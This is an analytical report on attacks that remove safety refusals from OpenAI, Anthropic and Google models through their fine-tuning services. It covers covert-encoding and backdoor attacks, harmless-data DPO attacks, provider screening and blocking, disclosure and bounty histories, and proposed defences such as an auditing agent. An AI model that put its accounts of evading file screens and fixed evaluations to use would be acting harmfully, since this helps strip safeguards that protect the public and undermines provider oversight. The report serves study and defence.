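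During training, the provider keeps a fixed copy of the original model and adjusts a second copy. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, give the objective of DPO, the algorithm OpenAI uses. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the preferred answer, y⁻ for the other answer, θ₀ for the original weights and θ for the weights in training. The loss for one pair is

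loss = −log σ( β × [ log p(y⁺ | x ; θ) − log p(y⁻ | x ; θ) − log p(y⁺ | x ; θ₀) + log p(y⁻ | x ; θ₀) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The expression in square brackets is the logarithm of a ratio. It measures how much training has raised the odds of the preferred answer against the other one.

Suppose the original model was twice as likely to give the short weather answer as the forecast, and the tuned model is four times as likely to give the forecast. The odds have grown eightfold. The customer's setting β determines how much more training will push:

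| | Loss before training | Loss after the odds grow eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| β = 2 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

When β is 2, the highest value OpenAI allows, the loss on this pair is already almost zero, so the model stays fairly close to its earlier behaviour. When β is 0.1, most of the loss remains and training keeps changing the model.

The loss depends only on the odds of the preferred answer against the other, so training can reduce it by making the preferred answer more likely or the other answer less likely. Supervised fine-tuning has no examples of what to avoid. OpenAI recommends first running a supervised job on the preferred answers, then a DPO job on the pairs.

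### Preference fine-tuning arrives without extra checks

OpenAI launched preference fine-tuning on 17 December 2024 for the August version of GPT-4o, at the same price per training token as supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI (2024) recommended it for tasks where people disagree about the ideal answer, such as creative writing and summaries. In earlier trials with trusted partners, Rogo AI, which builds an assistant for financial analysts, raised accuracy on its own test from 75% to over 80%.

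OpenAI's announcement set no eligibility rule for preference fine-tuning. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new reasoning model, o1, to developers on usage tier 5, so it was willing to restrict a launch. According to its changelog, it extended preference fine-tuning (DPO) to GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano on 4 June 2025.

OpenAI documents the same post-tuning evaluation for DPO as for supervised fine-tuning, with the same 13 categories and the same rule for blocking a model. It describes no test designed for preference pairs. When OpenAI launched DPO fine-tuning, researchers had known for over a year that harmless-looking data could weaken a model's refusals, and the company could have added a check specific to the new training method.

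Preference pairs also make it harder to screen honest customers' files. A business that wants its model to stop insulting people might include insults among the non-preferred answers. A check that judges each answer separately and flags every insult would reject the file, even though training on it should make the model more polite. OpenAI does not explain whether its screen treats preferred and non-preferred answers differently.

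### How reinforcement fine-tuning works

For reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer uploads prompts, any reference material needed for scoring, and a grader that gives each answer a numerical score. OpenAI then repeatedly samples answers, scores them and updates the weights until the data runs out or the customer stops the job.

OpenAI's worked example trains o4-mini to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy. The model must give a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and an explanation. One grader checks whether the verdict matches the reference exactly, and a second, itself a language model, rates the explanation from 0 to 1. The total is

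score = 0.5 × verdict + 0.5 × explanation

Suppose the right verdict is "needs review" and the model writes four different answers, each with a 25% chance of appearing. A simple update multiplies each probability by e raised to the power (score − average score) and then rescales the four so that they add up to 100%:

| Answer | Verdict | Explanation | Score | Score minus average | New probability |
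|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | +0.50 | 38% |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 30% |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 18% |
| D | 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 14% |

The expected score rises from 0.50 to 0.65 after one update, and the customer did not have to write answer A. OpenAI's real procedure changes billions of weights, so it also affects answers to other prompts, but it moves the expected score in the same direction.

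OpenAI warns that reinforcement fine-tuning cannot improve a model that has a 0% success rate on a task, because no answer earns a higher score than the rest.

### Who could use reinforcement fine-tuning?

OpenAI introduced reinforcement fine-tuning in December 2024 through a research programme listed in *12 days*, its series of daily announcements. Organisations working on complex tasks could apply, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils reinforcement fine-tuning to build specialized AI models for complex domains*. In OpenAI's demonstration, a tuned version of the small o1-mini outperformed the full o1 at identifying genes, with accuracy of up to 45%.

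When OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning more widely in May 2025, the verification rule applied only to that method on o4-mini, not to supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI opened the same day.

Verification was quick for at least one customer. About a month after the launch, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* that someone on the account had to upload pictures of their ID and face, which OpenAI accepted immediately. Greenblatt thought OpenAI might also require a minimum usage tier, but a customer could reach the fifth tier by spending $1,000. Unlike in the research programme, OpenAI did not ask for a description of the intended use. Verification gives OpenAI a person to hold responsible for misuse, but little information about what that person plans to train.

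Some customers disliked the requirement. In the forum thread *Is RFT actually available to the public?*, a customer who wanted to use reinforcement fine-tuning for education received an error message that o4-mini was an invalid model for the method. Another forum member blamed the verification rule, though the error message did not mention it, and objected to sending a selfie video to an outside company.

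Reinforcement fine-tuning cost $100 per hour of training, plus the cost of any language model used as a grader. According to Greenblatt, a customer on the fifth tier could run four jobs a day by default. Microsoft also offers the method on o4-mini and pauses a job once it has cost $5,000. The customer can then resume it with no further cost limit, so the pause protects the customer's budget rather than preventing misuse.

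### Which graders did OpenAI allow?

Customers had a good deal of freedom in writing graders. They could check for an exact text match, measure how similar two texts were, ask an OpenAI model for a score, or run their own Python code. They could also combine graders with arithmetic, as in the security example.

Greenblatt found several restrictions. OpenAI did not accept humans, other companies' models or the customer's own tuned models as graders. Python code ran in an isolated environment without internet access and could not call a language model. Each training example covered only one exchange, so a customer could not train the model through a longer conversation.

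Practical reasons could explain most of these restrictions, and OpenAI's guide does not present them as protection against attacks that remove safeguards. Human graders would slow the training, for instance, and any company that runs customers' code has to isolate it. The ban on tuned graders may still have some safety value, because it prevents a customer from scoring answers with a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

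In October 2025 OpenAI added custom graders and training on tool calls (requests by the model to use other software) to its private beta for GPT-5, so only the small group of customers in the beta could use them.

### What can OpenAI screen if the file has no answers?

According to its reinforcement fine-tuning guide, OpenAI automatically screens the prompts in the training and test files "for product safety reasons", beginning when the customer starts a job. The finished model then goes through the 13-category evaluation. A customer who pauses a job gets a usable copy of the partly trained model, which OpenAI also screens.

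The guide mentions no screening of the grader or of the answers the model writes during training. This leaves a gap in the documented checks, because the same harmful prompts can train a model to refuse more reliably or less reliably, depending on how the customer scores its answers.

Greenblatt's own experiment shows that a harmless training file can reveal little about what a model will learn. The file contained 300 topics related to AI, and the model had to write a joke about each. Each joke's score was its humour rating multiplied by its relevance rating, with a penalty for jokes over 270 characters. The model learned to cram long lists of references to the topic into its jokes. In one, a laptop indicts a toaster and unionises the household appliances. Greenblatt suspected that the relevance grader was rewarding the lists. Nobody could have predicted this style from the 300 topics, and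 Greenblatt had not intended it.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI could check more than the training file. The model writes its answers on OpenAI's computers, and each time the service measures progress, it stores the prompts, answers and scores for the customer to inspect. OpenAI could run a safety check on these records while training continues, but it does not say that it does. Greenblatt noted only that moderation was on by default and that OpenAI might be willing to remove it for safety research.

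The checks also make jobs take longer. Greenblatt ran roughly the smallest job possible, with 14 training prompts and 6 for measuring progress. It took two hours, though the training alone should have taken about 20 minutes. The rest of the time went to preparation, data validation and the final evaluation against OpenAI's usage policies.

### Jobs that OpenAI blocked

The post-tuning evaluation has blocked preference-tuned models whose training files had passed screening. In the forum thread *This fine-tuned model was blocked due to its tendency to produce outputs*, a customer described successfully tuning GPT-4o on 1,000 examples in a supervised job. The customer then ran a DPO job with the same 1,000 answers as preferred and 1,000 others as non-preferred. OpenAI accepted the files but blocked the finished model. Another customer reported the same problem.

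All the data was AI-generated, and the customer saw nothing wrong with it. Both jobs got the same result from the file screen but different results from the evaluation. The non-preferred answers or the different training objective may have weakened the model's refusals, or the difference may be due to chance if the model was close to a threshold.

By November 2025, a customer had also reported that a reinforcement fine-tuning job on mathematics problems failed on safety-policy grounds. These few complaints show that OpenAI applies its checks to both methods in practice, but they don't show how often the checks wrongly block a model.

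### Do the new methods weaken refusals?

For preference fine-tuning, researchers have tested closed models directly. In April 2026 Yoon and colleagues used DPO on all four OpenAI models that then supported it, with training data that contained no harmful text. They scored the tuned models on 300 harmful requests from the set that Qi and colleagues had built, asking for five answers to each:

| Model | Harmful answers before tuning | Harmful answers after DPO | Training cost |
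|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 12% | 59% | $1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | about 7% | 70% | $1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | about 10% | 55% | $0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | about 6% | 82% | $0.10 |

GPT-5 mini labelled each answer as harmful or not, so these figures are not comparable with the harmfulness rates that Qi and colleagues reported. On a sample of 288 answers, the model agreed with each of two human raters slightly more than 80% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 76% of the time.

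OpenAI already had its file screen and post-tuning evaluation by then, and all four models evidently passed, since the researchers could use them. DPO also weakened refusals more than any supervised method they tried with harmless data. The tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did slightly better than the originals on school mathematics, but all four models became worse at following precise instructions.

An ordinary customer could do similar damage by accident. Yoon and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with public weights, on preference data with a legitimate business purpose, and its share of harmful answers rose from 11.3% to 87.3%.

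The evidence on reinforcement fine-tuning comes from models with open weights. *Token Buncher* (2025) compared harmful reinforcement training with harmful supervised training. In supervised training, large updates to the weights removed more refusals than small ones but badly damaged the model's abilities. Reinforcement training removed more refusals than supervised training and did less damage. This makes it more worrying, because a model that has lost its refusals but kept its skills could give more competent help with a crime.

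No published study appears to have tested this attack on o4-mini or another closed model. *Token Buncher* reports experiments with full control of the training process, whereas OpenAI's customers face a file screen, limited graders and a final evaluation. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request would also give a grader few compliant answers to reward. These obstacles may make an attack through OpenAI's service harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

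### Did earlier attacks lead to the new limits?

Identity verification is the limit most likely to have been a response to the attacks, because it was new to fine-tuning and it deters misuse. But OpenAI was already using it to control access to its reasoning models. In the forum thread *Announcement* (2025), about the release of o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, a reply that its author later marked as outdated said that developers on the three lowest paid tiers would have to verify their identity. This was three weeks before customers could tune o4-mini. OpenAI therefore seems to have extended an existing rule for its reasoning models to their tuning, and the only evidence linking the rule to the attacks of 2023 is that it came after them.

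OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4.1 also suggests that the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did not prompt the verification rule for o4-mini. OpenAI added DPO for the GPT-4.1 family in June 2025, a month after introducing that rule, and its changelog mentions no verification requirement for the addition. If the attacks had prompted the rule, OpenAI would have had more reason to apply it to GPT-4.1, which customers could tune with the supervised method used in those attacks.

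## Did attacks published in 2024 and 2025 still succeed?

Attacks still succeeded, although attackers had to work harder than in 2023. Between June 2024 and October 2025, five research teams reported attacks that removed many or nearly all of a closed model's refusals. By then OpenAI was rejecting openly harmful training files and disabling some finished models, so researchers changed their data until a fine-tuning job passed these checks. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed one of these attacks, and OpenAI paid a reward for the report, but neither company announced a fix.

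### GPT-4 in June 2024

In June 2024, Halawi, Wei and colleagues published *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, a study of GPT-4. OpenAI had given them early access to GPT-4 fine-tuning as outside red-teamers, but their attack required only uploading data and setting the number of training passes, which an ordinary customer could also do.

The researchers first submitted an openly harmful file. OpenAI flagged 99% of the examples and rejected the job. This is consistent with the filter Zhan and colleagues noticed on GPT-4 in November 2023.

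The researchers then submitted data that looked harmless on inspection, and OpenAI accepted the job. The tuned model complied with 99.4% of 520 harmful instructions, compared with 0.6% for the original GPT-4. It complied only when a request was in a form the researchers had taught it. It refused all 520 in plain English, so a safety test using ordinary requests would have rated it slightly safer than the original.

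Answering in this form made the model less capable. On 1,172 science exam questions, it still beat Llama 2 70B, a leading model with public weights at the time, and came close to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The same attack failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not learn the new form. Halawi and colleagues concluded that such attacks may become more powerful as models improve.

The researchers told OpenAI about the attack more than 90 days before publishing, so the company knew of it by the beginning of April 2024 at the latest. They considered publication safe because OpenAI was limiting GPT-4 fine-tuning to trusted commercial partners at the time. They also suggested that providers might keep such limits on any model far more capable than those with public weights.

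OpenAI instead expanded access in August 2024, when it opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to every paid tier. The warning from Halawi and colleagues may have influenced the safety tests OpenAI announced with that launch, but the only evidence of a connection is the timing. Halawi and colleagues do not report a fix, and tests that used only ordinary requests would have missed their attack.

### What did OpenAI block on GPT-4o?

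*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest record of OpenAI's checks at work. The team, led from FAR AI, tried to fine-tune four OpenAI models on the same 15 files and recorded which jobs OpenAI stopped. The files covered three kinds of harmful material: answers to harmful requests, slanted political commentary and insecure computer code. The amount of harmful material varied, and one file of each kind had none.

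OpenAI stopped none of the jobs on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It stopped half of the 30 jobs on the two newer models:

| Kind of file | GPT-4o mini: jobs stopped | GPT-4o: jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Slanted political commentary | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Insecure code | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

OpenAI disabled the model after a post-tuning evaluation in 14 of the 15 cases and rejected the file at upload in the other.

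The evaluation was also inconsistent. OpenAI allowed four GPT-4o models trained on slanted commentary, although they had learned a strong political bias. The only GPT-4o model it blocked in that group was trained on harmless passages from books, yet it accepted another trained on the same kind of passages. Chance could explain why it blocked one and not the other, since harmless data can weaken refusals and bring a model close to the threshold for blocking.

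These results help date OpenAI's post-tuning block. In *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, a blog post of 30 October 2024, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had detected and disabled harmful versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI was therefore withholding finished models a year before customers complained about this in the developer forum. It apparently did not screen fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 in this way, so the model attacked in October 2023 had weaker checks than its successors.

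The researchers then tried a stronger attack on GPT-4o. OpenAI rejected an openly harmful version of the training data but accepted a later job. GPT-4o refused 94% of 50 harmful requests before tuning and 4% afterwards. With only 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from about 1% to 13%, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. One of the researchers thought of the attack in a morning and carried it out that afternoon.

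In their statement on safeguards, Bowen and colleagues write that they did not release the tuned models. They mention no report to OpenAI.

### A bug report and a bounty

In *No, of course I can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI and Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon on 1,000 examples that contained nothing harmful, for about $85. They then sent each model 300 harmful requests and used GPT-4o to judge the answers, after checking several hundred of its verdicts by hand. The share of harmful answers rose from 8.6% to 57% for GPT-4o and from 1.3% to 72% for Claude 3 Haiku.

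OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged about a tenth of the training examples, roughly the same share as in an ordinary harmless dataset. OpenAI accepted the file anyway. Customers have likewise found that the public tool poorly predicts what the tuning service will reject.

The paper also reports that older methods did badly on GPT-4o. OpenAI blocked an openly harmful file. Two earlier attacks that used harmless data produced harmful answers to 1.3% and 6% of requests, a lower rate than the untuned model's. Qi and colleagues had used one of them successfully on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Kazdan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may moderate tuned models more strictly than ordinary ones.

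These comparisons need some caution. The researchers write that "we do not test other attacks on production models" because of the cost, which contradicts their table of results. They also used only one pass through the data for each method, while Qi and colleagues had used several.

On 17 January 2025, Kazdan and colleagues told OpenAI about their attack, and on 23 January they filed a formal security report. OpenAI acknowledged the vulnerability on 21 February and paid them for reporting it through its bug bounty programme. OpenAI also approved a statement that its fine-tuning team had "confirmed their understanding of the vulnerability" and allowed publication. Anthropic endorsed a similar statement.

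The bounty shows that OpenAI considered the report valid, but not that it fixed the flaw, since a company can pay for a report of a flaw it doesn't yet know how to repair. The permission to publish doesn't show a fix either. OpenAI may have given it because it had fixed the flaw, considered it minor or saw no quick remedy.

### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models together

On 3 February 2025, while OpenAI was still considering that report, FAR AI published results for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three refused almost every harmful request before tuning, but each scored over 80% on a scale of harmfulness afterwards. Murphy and colleagues wrote that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks they used, and that developers "barely seem to be even trying" to defend tunable models.

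In July 2025 Murphy and colleagues extended the tests to GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and other models. They compared ten combinations of training data and prompts. For every provider, at least one method came close to the maximum score. A typical job cost about $50 and took 1.5 to 4 hours. The attack on GPT-4.1, released three months earlier, took ten minutes of work and less than an hour in total.

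Their scale, called StrongREJECT, measures the quality of answers as well as willingness to give them. A judge model marks whether the tuned model refused each of 60 requests and rates how specific and convincing each answer is. The score runs from 0 for a useless answer to 1 for a fully useful one. A model that answered everything moderately well could get the same score as one that refused half the requests and answered the rest perfectly, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the model answered 80% of the requests.

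Amazon rejected a kind of harmless data that OpenAI had accepted, so the researchers had to find a substitute. Their results for Google apply to its Vertex AI platform, and they warn that the simpler Gemini API behaves differently.

The researchers also tried several published jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick an untuned model into answering. These scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models, while the strongest fine-tuning attacks scored 0.8 or more. The researchers tested the general knowledge of four OpenAI models. Three scored about the same after tuning, and GPT-4.1 mini lost some of its ability.

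Neither the February post nor the main text of the July paper mentions any report to the three companies before publication. The researchers did publish their testing tools and suggested that providers use them on their own services.

### GPT-4.1 in October 2025

Li and colleagues achieved the highest success rates, attacking GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each in October 2025. OpenAI blocked their early attempts. After experiments they describe as extensive, they found data that passed both the file screening and the post-tuning evaluation. They repeated the attack five times on each model. Each run cost about $6 and took five to ten minutes.

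Success rates ranged from 95.7% to 99.5%, depending on the model and the set of requests. As in the study by Halawi and colleagues, the tuned models complied only when a request came in a form they had learned. They complied with at most 2.3% of ordinary requests, and their accuracy on science questions did not fall.

The way Li and colleagues counted successes makes these rates look higher than the results of other studies. They gave the model five attempts at each request and counted a success if any one of the five answers was fully harmful. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

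chance of at least one success in five = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

The attack on GPT-4o succeeded on 96.2% of the requests that Qi and colleagues had built. If each of five answers to a request had a 48% chance of being harmful, at least one would be harmful about 96.2% of the time, because 0.52⁵ is about 0.038. Some requests are easier than others, which would raise the average chance needed to reach that rate, so the share of individual answers that were harmful was between 48% and 96%.

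Li and colleagues write that their attack clearly exceeds the 57% that Kazdan and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, but the figures do not establish this, since 57% falls inside the range for Li and colleagues' attack. Li and colleagues did use a stricter standard, counting only answers with the highest harm score.

The researchers planned to share their findings with OpenAI only after publication, so OpenAI had no chance to respond before others could read about the attack.

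### Did the older attacks still work later?

A provider might have fixed an attack without announcing it, and outsiders can find out only by trying the attack again. Two later studies did this on OpenAI's service.

To test a new detection method, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, reproduced eight published attacks using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. All eight passed OpenAI's checks and produced harmful answers. The eight included two versions of the attack by Halawi and colleagues, the attack for which OpenAI had paid Kazdan and colleagues, and one from the 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues.

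The successful reproductions are good evidence that OpenAI had not closed the reported weaknesses by the time of the tests. The paper appeared in October 2025, almost eight months after the bounty and at least 18 months after OpenAI learned of the attack by Halawi and colleagues. However, the authors spread the attacks over three models, so some may have worked because they used an older one.

In April 2026 Yoon and colleagues compared their own preference-tuning attack with four earlier attacks that used harmless data. OpenAI consistently blocked one of the four, published in 2025, on all three GPT-4.1 models but accepted it on GPT-4o. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had learned to recognise the training pattern, which would mean it had added a defence against a particular published attack. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the test does not show whether the attack ever worked on GPT-4.1.

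OpenAI accepted the other three methods on every model, including the one for which it had paid the bounty 14 months earlier. These methods were much less effective than the new attack and seriously damaged the models' abilities. After tuning, GPT-4o's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 33% to between 8% and 13%, and GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82% to about 2%.

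Yoon and colleagues gave every method only ten training examples, while Kazdan and colleagues had used 1,000, so these weak results do not prove that the defence had improved. A customer who paid to train on 1,000 examples might still have obtained the original result.

### What did the checks stop?

The checks stopped openly harmful files. OpenAI rejected them in the tests by Halawi, Bowen and Kazdan and their colleagues, and Li and colleagues' first attempts to disguise harmful data also failed. In July 2025 Murphy and colleagues wrote that modern moderation systems blocked some earlier attacks, and that other attacks removed only part of a model's safeguards or made its answers worse. This is true of the simplest attacks of 2023, but the reproductions by Egler and colleagues show that it isn't true of all the earlier attacks.

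Screening also limited the harm from attacks by forcing attackers to use less effective training data. Google accepted any file, so Murphy and colleagues could train Gemini on openly harmful data alone and compare the result with training on the kind of file that OpenAI and Amazon accepted. The openly harmful data raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by about 50 percentage points more. The difference was 10 to 20 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was easier to attack. The benefit of screening therefore shrinks as models become easier to influence.

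The checks made attacks require more skill. In 2023, ten openly harmful examples were enough to get past GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. By 2025, an attacker needed a published method or some experience with OpenAI's screening, and probably several attempts. Attacks were still cheap, since none of the successful jobs on OpenAI's newer models cost more than about $100.

### How reliable are the success rates?

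The studies measure success in different ways, so the figures in this table do not show which attack was the strongest:

| Study | Model | Test requests | Result after tuning | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | GPT-4 | 520 | 99.4% | Answers in which the model complied |
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 50 | 4% | Refusals |
| Kazdan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 300 | 57% | Answers judged harmful |
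| Murphy and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and others | 60 | 0.8 or more out of 1 | Willingness combined with quality |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | About 300 | 96.2% | Requests with at least one fully harmful answer in five |

Small test sets matter least for judging whether an attack succeeded, because a rise from almost no harmful answers to a majority is far larger than chance would produce, even with 50 requests. They would matter more for ranking attacks, or for finding out whether a model still refuses requests in one narrow field such as biological weapons, because a set of 60 requests may contain only a handful from that field.

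All five studies used a language model as the judge. Such a judge can detect refusals fairly well, but it can't always determine whether an answer would work. In February 2025, Murphy and colleagues produced a version of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model with public weights, that scored over 93%. When they read its answers, they found that quality had dropped significantly and the model had stopped reasoning. They also acknowledge that StrongREJECT does not test whether an answer is correct.

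The 99.4% result from 2024 has the same problem. Murphy and colleagues scored the answers that Halawi and colleagues had collected and found them significantly less harmful than those from their own attack on GPT-4. The earlier model had agreed to almost every request, but its answers were less useful. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that attackers can remove refusals than that the resulting models would give competent help with a crime.

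Selection is a larger problem when estimating how often an attack gets past the checks. Researchers keep changing their data until a job passes, then publish the success rate of the resulting model. Most do not say how many jobs the provider stopped first. The published rates therefore overstate how often a casual attacker who tried once would succeed. They are more realistic for a determined attacker, because OpenAI does not seem to suspend accounts after a few rejected jobs.

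Outsiders also cannot see what a provider does after releasing a tuned model. Li and colleagues must have sent thousands of harmful requests to each of their tuned models and evidently got answers, so any real-time filtering was too weak to prevent that. Kazdan and colleagues print one sample answer from GPT-4o that breaks off with the words "Content moderated", which either a filter or the model itself could have written.

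The studies do not show how long an anonymous criminal could have kept using a fine-tuned model. OpenAI could have closed an account days or weeks after an attack, and it may be more lenient with researchers than with strangers. Halawi and colleagues had OpenAI's permission, and FAR AI had been publishing attacks on its models since 2023.

### How did the providers answer?

OpenAI's handling of reports became more formal between 2023 and 2025. Kazdan and colleagues gave three dates and quoted a statement the company had approved, unlike Zhan and colleagues in 2023. But the 2023 report led to a new filter, while the later one led to a payment and no known change to the service.

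Researchers did not always give providers a chance to act. Only two of the five teams describe telling a provider before publication. Google made its only known fix from this period in response to a report about a different kind of attack.

| Study | Notice to the provider | Provider's reply | Known retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues, June 2024 | OpenAI, more than 90 days before publication | Worked with the researchers; no fix reported | Still worked in a study of October 2025 |
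| Bowen and colleagues, 2024 | None described | None known | The same group used the method on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in July 2025, and it worked |
| Kazdan and colleagues, early 2025 | OpenAI, 17 January 2025; Anthropic, date not given | Both confirmed the finding; OpenAI paid a bounty on 21 February; no fix announced | Still worked on OpenAI's service in a study of October 2025; accepted but weak with ten examples in April 2026 |
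| Murphy and colleagues, February and July 2025 | None described | None known | None known |
| Li and colleagues, October 2025 | Planned for after publication | None known | None known |

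## Why do the checks miss attacks, and what might work better?

Most of the checks on a fine-tuning service judge one item at a time, so they can miss a file that teaches a model to misbehave when no single example in it looks wrong. The post-tuning evaluation tests the finished model, but only with questions the provider chose in advance. Researchers have proposed stronger remedies, and the one with the clearest error rates is an AI agent that audits each job. It caught 56.2% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but because attackers are rare, it would still stop far more honest customers than attackers. There is no public evidence that any provider uses it.

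### The limit of judging examples one at a time

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that a better pointwise check would not solve the problem. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

A biased coin illustrates the difficulty. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a single toss gives almost no sign of the bias, because a fair coin also lands heads or tails. The bias becomes clear only over many tosses.

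A pointwise check works like an inspector who sees one toss at a time. It applies a rule c to each example z and returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The provider rejects a file of n examples if

c(z₁) + c(z₂) + … + c(zₙ) > k

where k is the number of violations it tolerates. Suppose that every example in an attacker's file could just as well appear in an honest customer's file. Any rule that flags the attacker's examples will then flag the same examples when honest customers send them. The provider can tighten the rule, but only by turning away more legitimate business.

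Davies and colleagues need two assumptions to show that such files exist:

- Providers allow some requests that contain harmful text. A customer may want a threatening message translated or classified, for example, and OpenAI's published rules for its models permit this.
- A model's ordinary answers to similar questions vary in wording or content, so no single answer looks out of place.

The second assumption holds for almost any language model. The first depends on policy, and a provider could ban harmful text from training files altogether. That would hurt companies that build moderation tools, and it might not be enough. In a version of the test with no harmful text in the training files, GPT-4o still answered 69% to 98% of the prohibited questions correctly before any monitoring of its use.

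In the main test, Davies and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, which accepted their training files. They asked the tuned models multiple-choice questions about making explosives and violating copyright. With the better of the two attacks on GPT-4o, the model correctly answered 60 of 61 questions on explosives and all 39 on copyright.

They also built two monitors of their own to check each exchange with the tuned model. One looked for breaches of OpenAI's rules and the other for anything unusual or suspicious. With both running, GPT-4o's score fell only to 96.7% on explosives and stayed at 100% on copyright. The second attack's scores fell further, to 82.0% and 87.2%.

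The same monitors did much better against the earlier attack by Halawi and colleagues. GPT-4o answered between 62% and 100% of the questions correctly without the monitors, depending on the version of the attack and the subject, and between 16% and 34% with them. Pointwise monitoring of use is therefore worth having, even though it cannot stop every attack.

Davies and colleagues tested the attack on multiple-choice questions and describe how it might extend to longer answers, but they did not test this. Picking one of four options gives the attacker at most two bits of information, far less than written instructions would. They treated an answer as correct when several models agreed on it, so the questions may have been fairly easy and some of the answers counted as correct may be wrong. They also write that other attacks are probably more practical. Their paper is useful mainly as proof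 that one kind of check can fail, and it gives little evidence of how often criminals would use this method.

### Checks the argument does not cover

A check on many examples together can detect patterns that a check on each example alone cannot. In the same way, 1,000 tosses make it easy to tell a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from a fair one, because the first will show about 600 heads and the second about 500, give or take 16.

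Attacks are hard to detect in a training file because the provider doesn't know which pattern to look for, and any large file contains some patterns by chance. If a provider tested a harmless file for 1,000 patterns and each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm, it would get about ten false alarms.

Davies and colleagues looked briefly at this problem. When they made the pattern in the data more varied, which should make it harder to find, GPT-4o mini learned almost as well. They did not build a check on whole files, so their work does not show how well one would do. They encourage other researchers to study such checks and say they designed their own attack to evade only pointwise ones.

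*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes one check that compares many answers to find slanted content that an attacker has trained into a model on a particular task, such as summarising. An auditor finds the tasks on which the tuned model's word probabilities differ most from the original's, then searches the tuned model's answers for recurring content that is absent from the original's. Because the check targets bias, it might not detect a loss of refusals.

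Providers can also check accounts and patterns of use. An attacker who gets two bits per answer has to send a great many similar requests, all through the provider's computers. Attackers often leave evidence before that, too. In October 2025, the team that attacked GPT-4.1 had jobs blocked before it found data that passed. A provider that counted rejections per account would have noticed. But honest businesses also send thousands of similar requests, and some of the customers who complained about false refusals had several jobs rejected in a row.

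### Why a model can pass a fixed test

The argument about single examples doesn't apply to the post-tuning evaluation, which examines what the model has learned. But the attack by Halawi and colleagues showed that an evaluation using a fixed list of requests measures only how the model answers those requests in that wording.

Qi and colleagues had already demonstrated this on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. They trained in a backdoor, so that the model behaved badly only when a request contained a chosen signal. On 330 ordinary requests, 4.2% of its answers were fully harmful, compared with 1.8% for the untuned model. When the same requests contained the signal, the rate was 63.3%. A provider that allowed a rate of up to 5% on the ordinary requests would have passed the backdoored model.

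A longer test wouldn't help. If none of the prompts contains the signal, the measured rate will stay near 4% however many the provider sends. Keeping the test secret wouldn't help either, because the attacker only has to know which requests the provider is unlikely to try.

Egler and colleagues measured how much a fixed test misses by running the same 330 requests on models tuned with eight published attacks and on five harmless tuned models. The fixed test alone detected 19.4% of the attacks when the threshold allowed a 1% false-alarm rate, and 0.6% when it allowed no false alarms.

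### An agent that audits each job

Egler and colleagues wanted a test that would adapt to each job, so they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as an auditor. They gave it access to the training file, the original model and the tuned model. It could read examples, request a summary of the whole file, query both models, run code and run the fixed test. It could also rewrite the test requests to target anything suspicious it found in the file. After about 20 steps, it rated the job's risk from 0 to 10.

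The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless jobs. When it had all its tools and a score of 9 or 10 counted as an alarm, it detected the attack in 90 of the 160 audits (56.2%), with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught each of the eight attacks at least once. It did worst on a model that had picked up bad behaviour from data with no visible sign of it.

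The agent needed both the file and the models to do this well, because it used the file to decide what to ask the models. At the same false-alarm rate, it detected 23.1% of attacks with the file alone and 1.4% by questioning the models alone.

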